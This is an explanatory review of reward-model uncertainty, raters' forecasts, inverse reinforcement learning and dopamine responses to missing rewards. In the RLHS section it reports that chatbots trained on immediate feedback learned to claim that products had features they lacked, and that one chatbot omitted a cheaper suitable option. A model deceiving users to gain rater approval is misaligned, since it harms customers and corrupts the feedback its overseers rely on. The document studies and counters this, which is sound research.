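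The uncertainty in these models represents disagreement among raters, or more broadly the effect of anything that influences their choices but is hidden from the model. Siththaranjan and colleagues state that it is not meant to represent limited data, and it remains no matter how many comparisons the model is trained on. It could include chance in the outcome if raters saw how each answer turned out before choosing, but they normally see only the text.

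### Measuring what the reward model does not know

Researchers usually measure a reward model's epistemic uncertainty by training several versions of the model, or by estimating how much its weights could vary and still fit the data. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four such methods: two kinds of ensemble, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network, and a Bayesian method that calculates the uncertainty in the final layer. Each method produces a reward and a margin of error for every answer. The model's ranking of two answers counts as confident if their reward ranges don't overlap.

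The Bayesian method did best in most settings, but an ensemble beat it on one of the main training datasets. The size of the underlying language model and its earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the language model fixed and trained only a small addition worked much better when the language model had already learned to judge answers. The study didn't use any of these reward models to train a chatbot, so it doesn't show how much improving estimates of ignorance would help in practice.

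The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so members of an ensemble can agree about a comparison while giving each answer very different rewards. Suppose one member gives two answers rewards of 5 and 4, and another gives them 1 and 0. Both predict the same preference, but their rewards for each answer differ by 4, which can be mistaken for uncertainty. *RewardUQ* avoids this in its ensembles by adding a penalty that keeps rewards centred on zero, a step that the paper describes as often overlooked.

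### Turning uncertainty into a lower reward

Once a reward model outputs a distribution, a developer still needs one number to train the chatbot. Hahami and colleagues derive it by imagining an opponent who can make the rewards worse but pays a price, set by β, for straying from the learned distribution. The *effective reward* in the worst case is

r̃ = −β ln E[e^(−r/β)]

where E is the average over the distribution of possible rewards r. If the distribution is a normal curve with mean μ and variance σ², a standard result gives E[e^(−r/β)] = e^(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −β leaves

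r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β)

Suppose one answer has a mean reward of 2 and a variance of 1, and a second, safer answer has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.04. With β = 0.5, their effective rewards are 1 and 1.46, so the safer answer ranks higher. Raising β to 5 changes the effective rewards to 1.9 and about 1.5, which puts the first answer ahead.

The formula connects three rules that developers already use with ensembles. As β grows, the effective reward approaches the mean, and as β shrinks towards zero, it approaches the lowest score from any member. The intermediate rule, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, is exact when the scores are normally distributed but can be badly wrong otherwise. Suppose eight members give an answer a reward of 2 and two give it 0. With β = 0.1, the full formula gives 0.16, but subtracting the variance gives about −2, far below any member's score.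 Hahami and colleagues still recommend the simpler rule for small ensembles, which have too few members to estimate the shape of the distribution reliably.

The derivation does not prove that caution is right. Averaging over the uncertainty without an opponent removes the minus signs inside and outside the logarithm, so uncertainty raises the reward, to μ + σ²/(2β) for a normal distribution. Hahami and colleagues choose the cautious version because a chatbot in training tends to find answers that the reward model overrates. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how much caution helps.

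The variance in their formula should measure uncertainty due to gaps in what the reward model has learned, and they note that the formula is useful only if it does, though it can be calculated with any variance. With the distributions of Siththaranjan and colleagues, it would penalize answers that divide the raters, which may or may not be what a developer wants. Using it for chance in the outcome would be a mistake unless the developer meant to avoid risk. Suppose a treatment works 60% of the time and is worth 10 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected value is 6, but with β = 2 the effective reward is 1.8, so a chatbot trained this way would prefer a treatment that is certain to be worth 2. This aversion to risk would be an unintended effect of β, which the developer set to keep the chatbot close to the original model.

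## Raters' forecasts and the limits of inferring values from choices

People who rate a chatbot's medical advice usually have to guess whether the treatment will work. The treatment in the earlier example works 60% of the time and is worth 10 if it does, so a rater who knows the true chance values the advice at 6. If the chatbot writes that the treatment nearly always works, and the rater comes to expect a cure 95% of the time, the rater values the same advice at 9.5, even though the patient's chance of a cure is still 60%.

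The rater is scoring a forecast:

score = outcome value × the rater's estimate of outcome probability

A chatbot in training earns more reward by raising either the value of the outcome or the rater's estimate of its probability, and a confident tone is easier to produce than a better treatment. The reward rises whether the chatbot corrects an overly pessimistic rater or makes a false promise.

### Rating with hindsight

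Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing raters the consequences before they rate the chatbot's advice. They distinguish *foresight value*, the utility people expect given their beliefs after the conversation, from *hindsight value*, the utility averaged over outcomes from a separate model of the world. The chatbot can influence foresight value just by changing what people believe, but it can influence hindsight value only through what they do after reading its advice.

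In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model simulates how the user acts on the chatbot's advice and what happens as a result. The rater sees this outcome before giving feedback. Because the simulator works out the outcome without relying on the chatbot's claims, the chatbot can't get better feedback by distorting the facts. This holds even if the simulator makes mistakes, though those mistakes make the feedback less accurate.

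The main test simulated online shopping. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution and have three to choose from, but only the shop's chatbot can see their features. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy and picked the shop with the better service. It picked the shop without knowing whether its purchase was suitable when giving immediate feedback, and after finding out when giving *partial hindsight* feedback.

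Liang and colleagues measured the customer's actual utility separately. Buying nothing scores 0, buying an unsuitable item scores −1, and buying a suitable item scores the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid. For example, paying $1,860 when a suitable item was available for $1,438 scores 0.77. The table shows the results for a small chatbot, Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction also on a scale from −1 to 1. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot without the reward model that proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses.

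| Training | Feedback | Satisfaction | Actual utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable, yet customers were almost perfectly satisfied. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Hindsight feedback mostly fixed this, and utility was still positive, at 0.12, when the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes.

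The researchers then tested two chatbots with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Before people knew the outcome, they gave similar average ratings on a five-point scale to the chatbot trained on immediate feedback (3.74) and the one trained with hindsight (3.69). After they learned whether their item met the requirement, the first chatbot's average fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the item, was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second.

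This is good evidence that satisfaction can be a poor guide to utility, though the test was simple. The shop's chatbot could usually look up whether a product was suitable, so the experiment shows that hindsight discourages false statements of fact. It is weaker evidence of how hindsight affects advice whose outcome is a matter of chance.

Partial hindsight can also miss what a chatbot leaves out. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only a suitable $950 model, although another suitable model cost $770. The customer learned only about the item it had bought, so it had no reason to give the chatbot a lower rating.

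Liang and colleagues also prove a theorem about how much hindsight is enough. It assumes that the rater chooses by a Bradley-Terry rule, that the reward at each step lies between fixed limits, that later rewards count for less, and that the rater sees what happens for N steps. The rewards still to come can then change the comparison by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 9 when N is 0, about 3.1 when N is 10 and about 0.05 when N is 50. With enough steps, the rater chooses almost as if the whole future were visible. But the theorem covers only how far ahead the rater sees. It doesn't cover a simulator that shows the wrong outcome or, as with the dishwasher, leaves something out.

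### Forecasting what the agent will do

Raters of robots and self-driving cars often judge short clips, and they may also consider what the machine would do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better only if the car steers perfectly. A rater who overestimates the car's steering will prefer the clip of the cliff road, and a car trained on that preference could drive off the cliff.

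Their model replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula with the *advantage* of each action, meaning how much more future reward it brings than the agent's usual behaviour in the same situation. The usual behaviour is whatever the rater imagines. Suppose a safe action earns 0 and a risky one leads to a point where the agent either wins 1 or loses 1. If the agent wins with probability q, the risky action is worth q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. A rater who believes that q is 0.7 values the risky action at 0.4 and prefers it, even if q is really 0.4 and the action is worth −0.2.

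Dandekar and colleagues prove that if the rater's estimate of an action's value differs by δ from the ideal estimate for training, the agent loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in total discounted reward. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.5 reduces that total by at most 5. The proof assumes that each clip shows a single step, that raters choose without noise, and that the agent stores a separate action for every state and follows every preference. The bound doesn't carry over directly to neural networks, in which a change in one situation can affect behaviour in others.

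They also ran a simulation in which an agent crossed a small grid with cliffs and sometimes moved at random. The simulated raters assumed a level of randomness that could be wrong. The table shows the agent's average return after training.

| Randomness assumed by the rater | Actual 0 | Actual 0.1 | Actual 0.3 | Actual 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
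| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

A correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. Assuming a perfect agent when the actual randomness was 0.5 worsened the result by about 1.1, compared with about 4.5 for the opposite mistake. Assuming a perfect agent was therefore a fairly safe default, at least in this grid.

To find out whether beliefs affect real raters, the researchers showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well and another a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one faster drive and one more cautious drive in each pair. After attention checks, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash favoured cautious drives more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither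 group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis also used only answers given with extreme confidence.

Dandekar and colleagues conclude that beliefs about the car changed people's preferences. They advise developers to show raters typical examples of what the agent currently does, and warn that choosing flattering examples would be manipulation. The advice is sensible, but the results have more than one possible explanation. A crash video might make people think that this car is more likely to crash, or it might make crashing seem worse. People's choices between clips are consistent with both explanations, but those who had seen the crash also wrote less favourably about the car's skills, which supports the first.

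### Trading probability against value

The same ambiguity affects almost any choice under uncertainty. Suppose Anna and Ben are each deciding whether to drive fast, drive slowly or stay at home. Anna thinks there is a 10% chance of ice and dreads an accident. Ben thinks the chance is 50% but would mind an accident much less.

| Option | Value if dry (both) | Value if icy (Anna) | Expected value (Anna) | Value if icy (Ben) | Expected value (Ben) |
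|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | 10 | −45 | 4.5 | −5 | 2.5 |
| Drive slowly | 4 | −9 | 2.7 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We can get Ben's probabilities and values by rescaling Anna's. Multiplying her probability of ice by 9 raises it from 0.1 to 0.9. The probabilities of ice and no ice now add up to 1.8, so we divide both by 1.8 to get 0.5 each. We then divide all her values for outcomes on an icy road by 9. Together, these changes divide every expected value by 1.8, so Anna and Ben will rank any set of options in the same order.

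Choice frequencies don't help separate their values from their forecasts either. If all of Ben's values were 1.8 times as large, his expected values would equal Anna's, and the Bradley-Terry formula would predict the same choice frequencies for both. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) gives the general rule. If we replace the probability p(s) of each state s with any other probability q(s) above zero and multiply the utilities in that state by p(s)/q(s), every expected utility stays the same.

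The difference matters once someone has better information. If Anna and Ben both trust a forecast that puts the chance of ice at 30%, Anna should drive slowly, which is worth 0.1 to her, compared with −6.5 for driving fast. Ben should drive fast, which is worth 5.5 to him. An AI system that forecasts better than its users needs to combine its own probabilities with their values, which it can't infer from their past choices.

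Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that money is worth the same to a person whatever happens, so that bets reveal beliefs. When this assumption fails, utility is *state-dependent*. In Tsakas's example, a man is paralysed by illness and his wife privately thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering. She would pay at most $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money were worth the same to her in both cases, this limit would imply that she thinks he has a 90% chance of recovering. But she values money 81 times as much if he recovers, because they can enjoy it together. At a price of $10,000, the 10% chance of losing the premium, weighted by 81, balances the 90% chance of gaining $90,000 after the premium.

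The statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory of choice relies on the assumption, admitted in a letter that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it". Some theorists deny that it is a problem, because both explanations predict the same bets. Tsakas answers that people also use beliefs for purposes other than predicting bets. If the husband's employer would renew his contract only if his chance of recovery were above 80%, an inferred belief of 90% would lead to the wrong decision.

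### Inferring rewards from behaviour over time

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour over many steps. Economists use a similar method, called *dynamic discrete choice*, for example to predict how people would respond to a lower tax on new cars. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two fields and find that in both, many combinations of rewards, beliefs and discount factors lead to identical behaviour, which makes the rewards hard to infer.

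An agent's choices alone can't determine both its rewards and its beliefs, because there are too many unknowns. With 10 states and 3 actions, an observer can learn 20 independent choice probabilities, two for each state. But there are 30 rewards, one for each action in each state, and the agent's beliefs about where each action leads involve another 300 probabilities.

Knowing those beliefs would not be enough. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent that takes better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones. They prove that any value function v fits the agent's behaviour if the reward for action a in state s is

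f(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Here π(a|s) is the observed probability of the action, λ measures how random the agent's choices are, and the last term is the discounted average of v in the next state.

Suppose a student chooses to study, which always leads to a degree a year later, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Studying might bring no reward and the degree 10, which is worth 9 a year in advance, or studying might bring 9 and the degree nothing. The student behaves identically in both cases. Now suppose the college starts to fail half its students. Studying is then worth only 4.5 to a student who wants the degree but still 9 to one who enjoys studying. If a job is worth 6, only the student who enjoys studying will stay. If the observer doesn't know the student's beliefs, it is also possible that the student values the degree at 20 and expected all along to have a 50% chance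 of getting it.

Researchers deal with this by adding assumptions. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, that the discount factor is known, and that one action in each state has a known reward, such as zero for leaving a market. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed reward is wrong, a model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still make wrong predictions when circumstances change. They also cite research showing that some predictions are reliable even when the rewards remain ambiguous.

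The observer also has to know how the agent turns rewards into actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse three standard models, one of perfect choice and two of noisy choice, and show that the reward is ambiguous under all of them. None of the three describes people accurately. Someone who keeps taking bad bets might enjoy risk, overestimate the odds or plan poorly. Learning the rewards and the decision rule together from the same behaviour doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a learner looking for the simplest joint explanation always has degenerate solutions available.

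### What extra information costs

If the observer already knows the reward, choices can reveal beliefs. Tennis comes close to this, because a server presumably just wants to win, so a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) studied elite players' choices to serve to the receiver's left, right or body. From the serves and their results, it estimated the beliefs that best explained each player's choices, then compared these beliefs with estimates of how well the serves actually worked. It concluded that players chose poorly mainly because they had wrong beliefs, not because they were unable to plan. With the best choice of serves, Rafael Nadal would have won 91.5% of his service games against Novak Djokovic instead of 71%, provided that Djokovic didn't adapt.

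Knowing the reward was not enough to infer the players' beliefs, though. A fully flexible model would have needed 4,536 numbers for each pair of players, so the researchers described the beliefs with a formula that had 32. They also had to assume how far ahead players think, which changes the answer. If Nadal plans the whole game when serving to Roger Federer, his inferred beliefs imply that he wins 64% of his service games. If he thinks only about the current point, they imply 81%. He actually won 79%. Among ten pairs of players, the best-fitting model assumed that the server thinks only about the current point for four pairs, only about the current serve for three, and about the whole game for one. For the other two, a purely statistical description of the serves fitted better. Most chatbot tasks also lack a reward as clear as winning.

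Another way is to ask people for their beliefs separately. But stated probabilities can shift with the stakes, as they did in the small language models that Yamin and colleagues tested. Paying people for accurate forecasts doesn't fix this if they care about the outcome. Under a standard payment rule, the wife in Tsakas's example would do best to report a 90% chance that her husband recovers, because money is worth much more to her if he does. Tsakas points out that any such payment is a set of bets, so it has the same problem as other bets.

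His solution is to ask about something she has no stake in. Suppose a coin toss decides whether her husband receives an experimental drug or a placebo, and she isn't told which. Researchers ask her how likely it is that he got the placebo if he recovers, and how likely if he doesn't. Once she knows whether he is well, she has no reason to care which he took, so the usual payments work. If she answers 20% and 60%, her overall chance of recovery x must satisfy

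0.2x + 0.6(1 − x) = 0.5

because the placebo has a 50% chance overall. This gives x = 0.25. Her estimate of his chance of recovery with the placebo is then 0.2 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 10%, which is her original belief. The method requires a suitable side question and a person who updates probabilities correctly, or extra data to correct for one who doesn't.

Liang and colleagues remove the rater's forecast from the score by revealing the outcome before the rating, but developers then have to wait for real outcomes or trust a simulator's probabilities. This method can also underweight rare disasters. If a risky action turns out well 90% of the time and is otherwise catastrophic, as in the example from *ResponseRank*, raters who see one outcome at a time will prefer it to the safe action 90% of the time. A reward model trained on their comparisons will rank the risky action higher, however bad the catastrophe.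 To avoid this, raters would have to report how good or bad each outcome was.

Observing choices under different information can also help, but only with some kinds of information. Suppose Anna and Ben hear a report that is three times as likely on icy days as on dry ones. Anna's estimate of ice rises from 10% to 25% and Ben's from 50% to 75%, and both decide to drive slowly. Their choices still match because the report multiplies each person's odds of ice by the same factor. The 30% forecast separates them because it replaces their own estimates with a known number. That works only if people accept the number, and researchers often have to ask about hypothetical situations. Tsakas considers Jay Lu's method promising. It uses how often people choose each option under different information, but it needs many observations.

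For behaviour over time, Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the reward, up to a constant, by watching the same agent in two sufficiently different environments or with two different discount factors. Seeing whether the student stays after the college starts to fail people is an example of using two environments. The observer and the agent must both know the probabilities in both environments, and the agent's rewards must stay the same.

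## What a missing reward is evidence of

An observer who sees only a person's choices often can't separate what the person values from what the person expects. A learner has a similar problem when an expected reward does not come, because an empty food tray can have several causes.

### Five readings of an omission

Suppose a rat has received a food pellet after a light on nine trials out of ten. On the next trial, the rat finds no pellet.

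| Reading | What happened | What the rat should change |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The light still brings food 90% of the time, and this was one of the other trials | Nothing |
| Lower probability | The light brings food only 70% of the time, and the rat had been lucky so far | The outcome probability |
| Changed situation | The experimenter has stopped the food | Its belief about which situation it is in |
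| Delay | The pellet will arrive ten seconds late | The time at which it expects food |
| Unseen reward | The pellet fell through the floor | Nothing about the light, because the rat did not see the outcome |

None of these five readings gives the rat a reason to think a pellet is worth less, because a rat that gets no food learns nothing about how food tastes or how filling it is. Yet Rescorla and Wagner's rule lowers the only number it updates in all five cases.

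The rat can't identify the right reading from one trial, but it can work out how likely each one is.

### Bad luck or the end of the rewards

Bayes' rule gives the exact answer when there are two possibilities. The learner multiplies the prior odds by the probability of the new evidence under one possibility, divided by its probability under the other.

Suppose the odds that rewards have stopped are 1 to 99 before the first omission. If they have stopped, an omission is certain. If they still come with probability p, an omission has probability 1 − p. Each omission therefore multiplies the odds by

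1 / (1 − p)

The factor is 2 for p = 0.5 and 10 for p = 0.9. The table converts the resulting odds into the probability that rewards have stopped.

| Omissions in a row | If p was 0.5 | If p was 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2% | 9% |
| 2 | 4% | 50.3% |
| 3 | 7% | 91% |
| 5 | 24% | 99.9% |
| 7 | 56% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 91% | over 99.9% |

The learner considers it more likely than not that the reward schedule has changed after seven omissions in the first case and after two in the second. If rewards had been certain (p = 1), a single omission would be enough to show the change. This is one reason to expect the partial reinforcement extinction effect.

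This result differs from theories in which animals stop after missing a fixed number of expected rewards. Seven omissions at p = 0.5 amount to 3.5 missing rewards, while two omissions at p = 0.9 amount to 1.8. The two accounts nearly agree when rewards are rare. At p = 0.1 the learner needs 44 omissions, or 4.4 missing rewards, and the number of missing rewards approaches 4.6 as p falls toward zero.

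This calculation doesn't use the size of the reward, which matters only when the learner decides what to do. After seven omissions at p = 0.5, the chance of a reward on the next trial is about 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.22. Pressing a lever is then worthwhile if the reward has a value of 10 and the effort has a value of −1, but not if the reward has a value of 2.

The same method works for a learner that sometimes misses rewards. If it notices only a fraction q of the rewards that arrive, the factor becomes 1/(1 − pq). With p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, each apparent omission multiplies the odds by about 3.6 instead of 10, and the learner needs four of them to pass even odds. If it knows that it was not looking, q is 0 and the odds don't change, so it has to record "not seen" differently from "no reward".

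### Bad luck or a lower probability

Rewards may also have become rarer without stopping, or the learner may have misjudged their probability from the start. How far one omission should lower the estimate then depends on how much the learner has already seen. A simple Bayesian estimate, for a learner that began with no opinion, is

(rewards + 1) / (trials + 2)

This estimate is 0.5 after four rewards in eight trials, and one more omission lowers it to 5/11, or about 0.45. It is also 0.5 after 49 rewards in 98 trials, but one more omission lowers it only to 50/101, or about 0.495. A fixed learning rate of 0.2 would lower it to 0.4 in both cases.

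Gershman's *Dopamine, Inference, and Uncertainty* (2017) builds this idea into temporal-difference learning. The model stores a margin of error with each prediction and learns faster when that margin is wide. It also estimates *volatility*, or how quickly the world changes. This estimate rises when the squared prediction error exceeds the variance the model predicted, and a higher estimate speeds up later learning.

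For example, a missing reward produces a squared error of 0.25 for both the gamble and the sure reward from the start of the report. That equals the gamble's variance but exceeds the sure reward's variance of zero, so only the sure reward seems to have changed.

Brains sometimes treat a reward missed by chance as a reason to expect less. *Action selection performance of a reconfigurable basal ganglia inspired model* describes an experiment by Nakahara and colleagues in which monkeys received a reward after a stimulus half the time. As unrewarded trials accumulated, the dip in dopamine firing at each omission became smaller and the response to the next reward became larger. A learner would produce this pattern if it lowered its reward estimate slightly after every omission. After long experience with a fixed probability of 0.5, the estimate should hardly have changed.

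Gershman's model assumes that the world changes gradually. It keeps only one set of predictions, which it overwrites faster or slower, so if food stops and later returns, the model has to relearn the old prediction.

### Late or not coming

At first, a missing reward may only be late. According to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, when a reward is delayed, dopamine neurons fire less at the usual time and more when it arrives.

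In a 1998 experiment, Jeffrey Hollerman and Wolfram Schultz sometimes gave monkeys juice half a second early. Dopamine neurons responded strongly to the early juice, but their firing did not dip half a second later, when the juice normally came. A simple temporal-difference model that only tracks time since the cue would produce a dip, because it still predicts juice at the usual time. The neurons behaved as if the trial's reward had already come. Whether the lack of juice counts as an omission therefore depends on what the animal believes about the trial.

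Starkweather, Babayan and colleagues (2017), in *Dopamine reward prediction errors reflect hidden-state inference across time*, tested this idea in mice with two tasks. In both, an odour signalled that water would follow after a variable delay. The tasks differed only in that the water always came in the first and failed to come on 10% of trials in the second. As the wait lengthens, a mouse should become more confident that water is about to arrive in the first task, and less confident that it will arrive at all in the second.

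If the water always comes, the mouse should expect it more strongly the longer it waits, because fewer possible moments remain. If the water sometimes fails to come, a long wait is also evidence that the trial is unrewarded. When 10% of trials are unrewarded, the chance that water is still coming falls from 90% at the start to 82% by the time half of all rewards would have arrived, and to 31% by the time 95% would have. If the last 5% of rewards all come at the latest possible moment, a mouse that has waited until then can be certain of water in the task where it always comes, but should give it a 31% chance in the task where it sometimes doesn't.

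The dopamine responses matched this reasoning. When the water always came, neurons responded less to late rewards than to early ones, consistent with the mouse expecting late rewards more. When 10% of rewards were missing, neurons responded more to late rewards. Researchers call whether a trial will be rewarded a *hidden state*, because the mouse does not see it. The probabilities the mouse assigns to the possible hidden states are its *belief state*.

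In *Medial prefrontal cortex shapes dopamine reward prediction errors under state uncertainty*, Starkweather, Gershman and Uchida (2018) repeated the result with four mice in each task and delays of 1.2 to 2.8 seconds. They also tested the simpler explanation that late responses are larger because mice time long intervals less precisely and so predict late rewards poorly. After another odour, the water always came at exactly 2.8 seconds if it came. Neurons responded less to this water than to water that came at 2.8 seconds when the delay varied, so poor timing can't explain the whole effect.

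The researchers then used a drug to silence many neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain. Dopamine responses no longer increased with delay in the task with missing rewards, but they still decreased with delay in the task with certain rewards. The mice could evidently still keep time, but their dopamine responses no longer reflected the chance that a late reward was not coming. Individual neurons varied considerably, though. Without the drug, responses increased with delay in 29 of the 41 neurons recorded in the task with missing rewards, but the trend was statistically significant in only nine, and one neuron showed a significant trend in the opposite direction.

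The researchers supplied the 2017 model's possible states by hand, so it did not explain how a mouse might discover them. *Online reinforcement learning of state representation in recurrent network* reports that later work removed this step. An artificial neural network with feedback connections, trained only to predict reward, developed similar internal states and reproduced the dopamine pattern.

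### Inferring a new situation

A missing reward can be evidence that another option will now be rewarded. In a 2010 experiment by Ethan Bromberg-Martin and colleagues, only one of two sides brought monkeys a reward, and the rewarded side switched from time to time. When the usual side went unrewarded, the monkeys could infer that the other side would now be rewarded. Their dopamine neurons responded more strongly to the cue for that side before the monkeys had received any reward there since the switch. A learner that changes only the value of the option it has just tried could not produce this response.

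An unexpected amount can be evidence about the situation too. *Belief state representation in the dopamine system* reports on 11 mice that smelled the same odour before every reward. The rewards came in blocks of five trials, either all small or all big. In rare blocks, the researchers gave medium rewards instead. On the second trial of a medium block, dopamine neurons responded as if the mouse had been expecting either the small reward or the big one. The mice seem to have used the first amount to decide which kind of block they were in.

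This way of learning could explain a long-standing puzzle about extinction. After an animal stops responding, its behaviour often comes back without new training. It may return after a rest (*spontaneous recovery*), in a different room (*renewal*), or after a free reward (*reinstatement*). If omissions simply erased the old prediction, the animal would have to relearn it before the behaviour could return.

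In 2007, David Redish and colleagues proposed that animals learn values within a situation while also working out which situation they are in. A long run of omitted rewards leads the animal to treat the situation as a new one, in which the cue predicts nothing. The old situation keeps its value, and the behaviour returns when something suggests that the old situation is back. Samuel Gershman, David Blei and Yael Niv developed a Bayesian version of this idea in 2010.

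A simplified calculation shows how the old memory survives. The learner keeps one value for the old situation and another for the new one. After each omission, it lowers the old value by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the probability that the old situation still holds. As before, the reward has size 1, p = 0.9, the learning rate is 0.2 and the prior odds are 1 to 99.

| Omissions in a row | Probability of the old situation | Value in the old situation | Value for a single-number learner |
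|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 91% | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 9% | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| 20 | almost 0% | 0.65 | 0.01 |

After three omissions, the learner is nearly sure that it is in a new situation, so the old value stays at 0.65 however long extinction lasts. If the animal then returns to the original room or finds a free pellet, the old situation becomes likely again and most of the old expectation returns. Explaining spontaneous recovery requires the further assumption that situations are more likely to change the longer the animal has been away.

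The calculation also implies that an ambiguous change erases more of the old memory than an obvious one. If p was 0.5, the learner takes much longer to conclude that anything has changed, and it keeps lowering the old value in the meantime. That value falls from 0.5 to 0.13, a loss of about three quarters, compared with just over a quarter for the reliable reward.

Gershman and colleagues tested a version of this prediction in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*. Rats learned that a tone meant a shock. During extinction, some rats still received a few shocks, which became gradually rarer so that no abrupt change marked a new situation. Their fear returned less afterwards than that of rats whose shocks had stopped abruptly, even though they had received more shocks in total. It is hard to explain why extra shocks would lead to less fear if the rats learned only a single estimate.

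The return of behaviour alone is weaker evidence that animals infer situations, because the model of Morén and Balkenius could also produce it. Spontaneous recovery would occur if the model's omission estimate faded with time, and renewal would occur if that estimate applied only in the room where the omissions happened. The model less easily explains why monkeys raised their estimate of one side after an omission on the other, because its omission estimate can only lower an expectation.

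### Rewards that come without the cue

An animal can also lose interest in a cue that is as reliable as before. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) trained mice with one odour that was followed by water 75% of the time and another that was never followed by water. On 40% of trials there was neither odour nor water. For one group, the researchers then began giving water without warning on 75% of those blank trials.

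The first odour was still followed by the same amount of water 75% of the time. But over five sessions, the mice licked less and less in anticipation after smelling it, and their dopamine response to it weakened.

Psychologists have traditionally explained such results by *contingency*, which they often measure as

ΔP = P(reward with the cue) − P(reward without the cue)

At first, ΔP was 0.75 − 0 = 0.75. Afterwards, half of the trials without the first odour brought water, so ΔP fell to 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25.

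Another group got the same extra water, but a third odour signalled it. ΔP for the first odour also fell to 0.25, yet these mice kept licking as much as before, and their dopamine response weakened less. ΔP therefore can't be the whole explanation. These mice also drank as much water as the others, so thirst doesn't explain the difference.

Qian and colleagues explain the results with temporal-difference errors. When an odour appears, the error is the value of what follows the odour minus the value of the wait before it. If these are 0.75 and 0, the error is 0.75. Water delivered without a preceding odour can come at any time, which makes the wait valuable. If the wait's value rises to 0.3 and nothing else changes, the error at the odour falls to 0.45. When an odour precedes every delivery of water, a mouse can learn that no water will come until it smells an odour.

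This explanation depends on how the model represents the wait. A version that didn't represent it predicted no change in either group, and a version that assumed perfect timing of the whole task predicted a weaker response in both. A theory that can fit different results by changing its states is hard to disprove, so it matters that the neural networks Qian and colleagues also trained to predict the rewards learned states similar to those in the best hand-built model.

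The mice that had received unannounced water later went through extinction. After restoring the original training conditions, the researchers withheld all water for three sessions, and the mice gradually licked less after the odour. The licking and the dopamine response returned when the water did. A quick return suggests that the mice had kept something of the old prediction, though it doesn't show in what form.

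### The dip in dopamine firing

The best-known neural response to an omission is a pause in dopamine firing at the time the reward was due. This pause has less room to vary than the response to an unexpected reward. According to *Updating dopamine reward signals*, dopamine neurons fire only three to five times a second at rest, and a surprising reward can triple that rate. In a fifth of a second, a neuron that fires four times a second at rest produces 0.8 spikes on average, and 2.4 after a surprising reward. An omission can remove at most 0.8 spikes, so losing a medium reward and losing a large one might both silence the neuron completely.

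The length of a pause in firing can carry information that its depth can't, so *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* recommends measuring the whole period of reduced firing. In *Statistics of Midbrain Dopamine Neuron Spike Trains in the Awake Primate*, Bayer, Lau and Glimcher (2007) found that bursts and pauses together seemed to represent the prediction error continuously, though not in proportion to its size.

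But pause length is ambiguous. A long pause might mean that the missing reward was large, or that the animal was unsure when to expect it. Models in which animals time rewards imprecisely also produce long, shallow pauses. The pause can last up to a second, much longer than the burst after a reward.

A pause in firing is a small signal in each dopamine neuron, but it may still have a large effect. *Updating dopamine reward signals* compares the pause to the lights going out in a dim auditorium, which the audience would notice more than a threefold increase in brightness. Almost all dopamine neurons pause together, which also makes the signal easier to detect.

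Chang, Esber and colleagues (2016) provide more direct evidence that the pause matters in *Brief optogenetic inhibition of dopamine neurons mimics endogenous negative reward prediction errors*. They used light to stop dopamine neurons briefly at the moment of reward, and this had the same effect on learning as a natural negative error. A short pause can teach an animal to expect less even when the reward arrives as usual.

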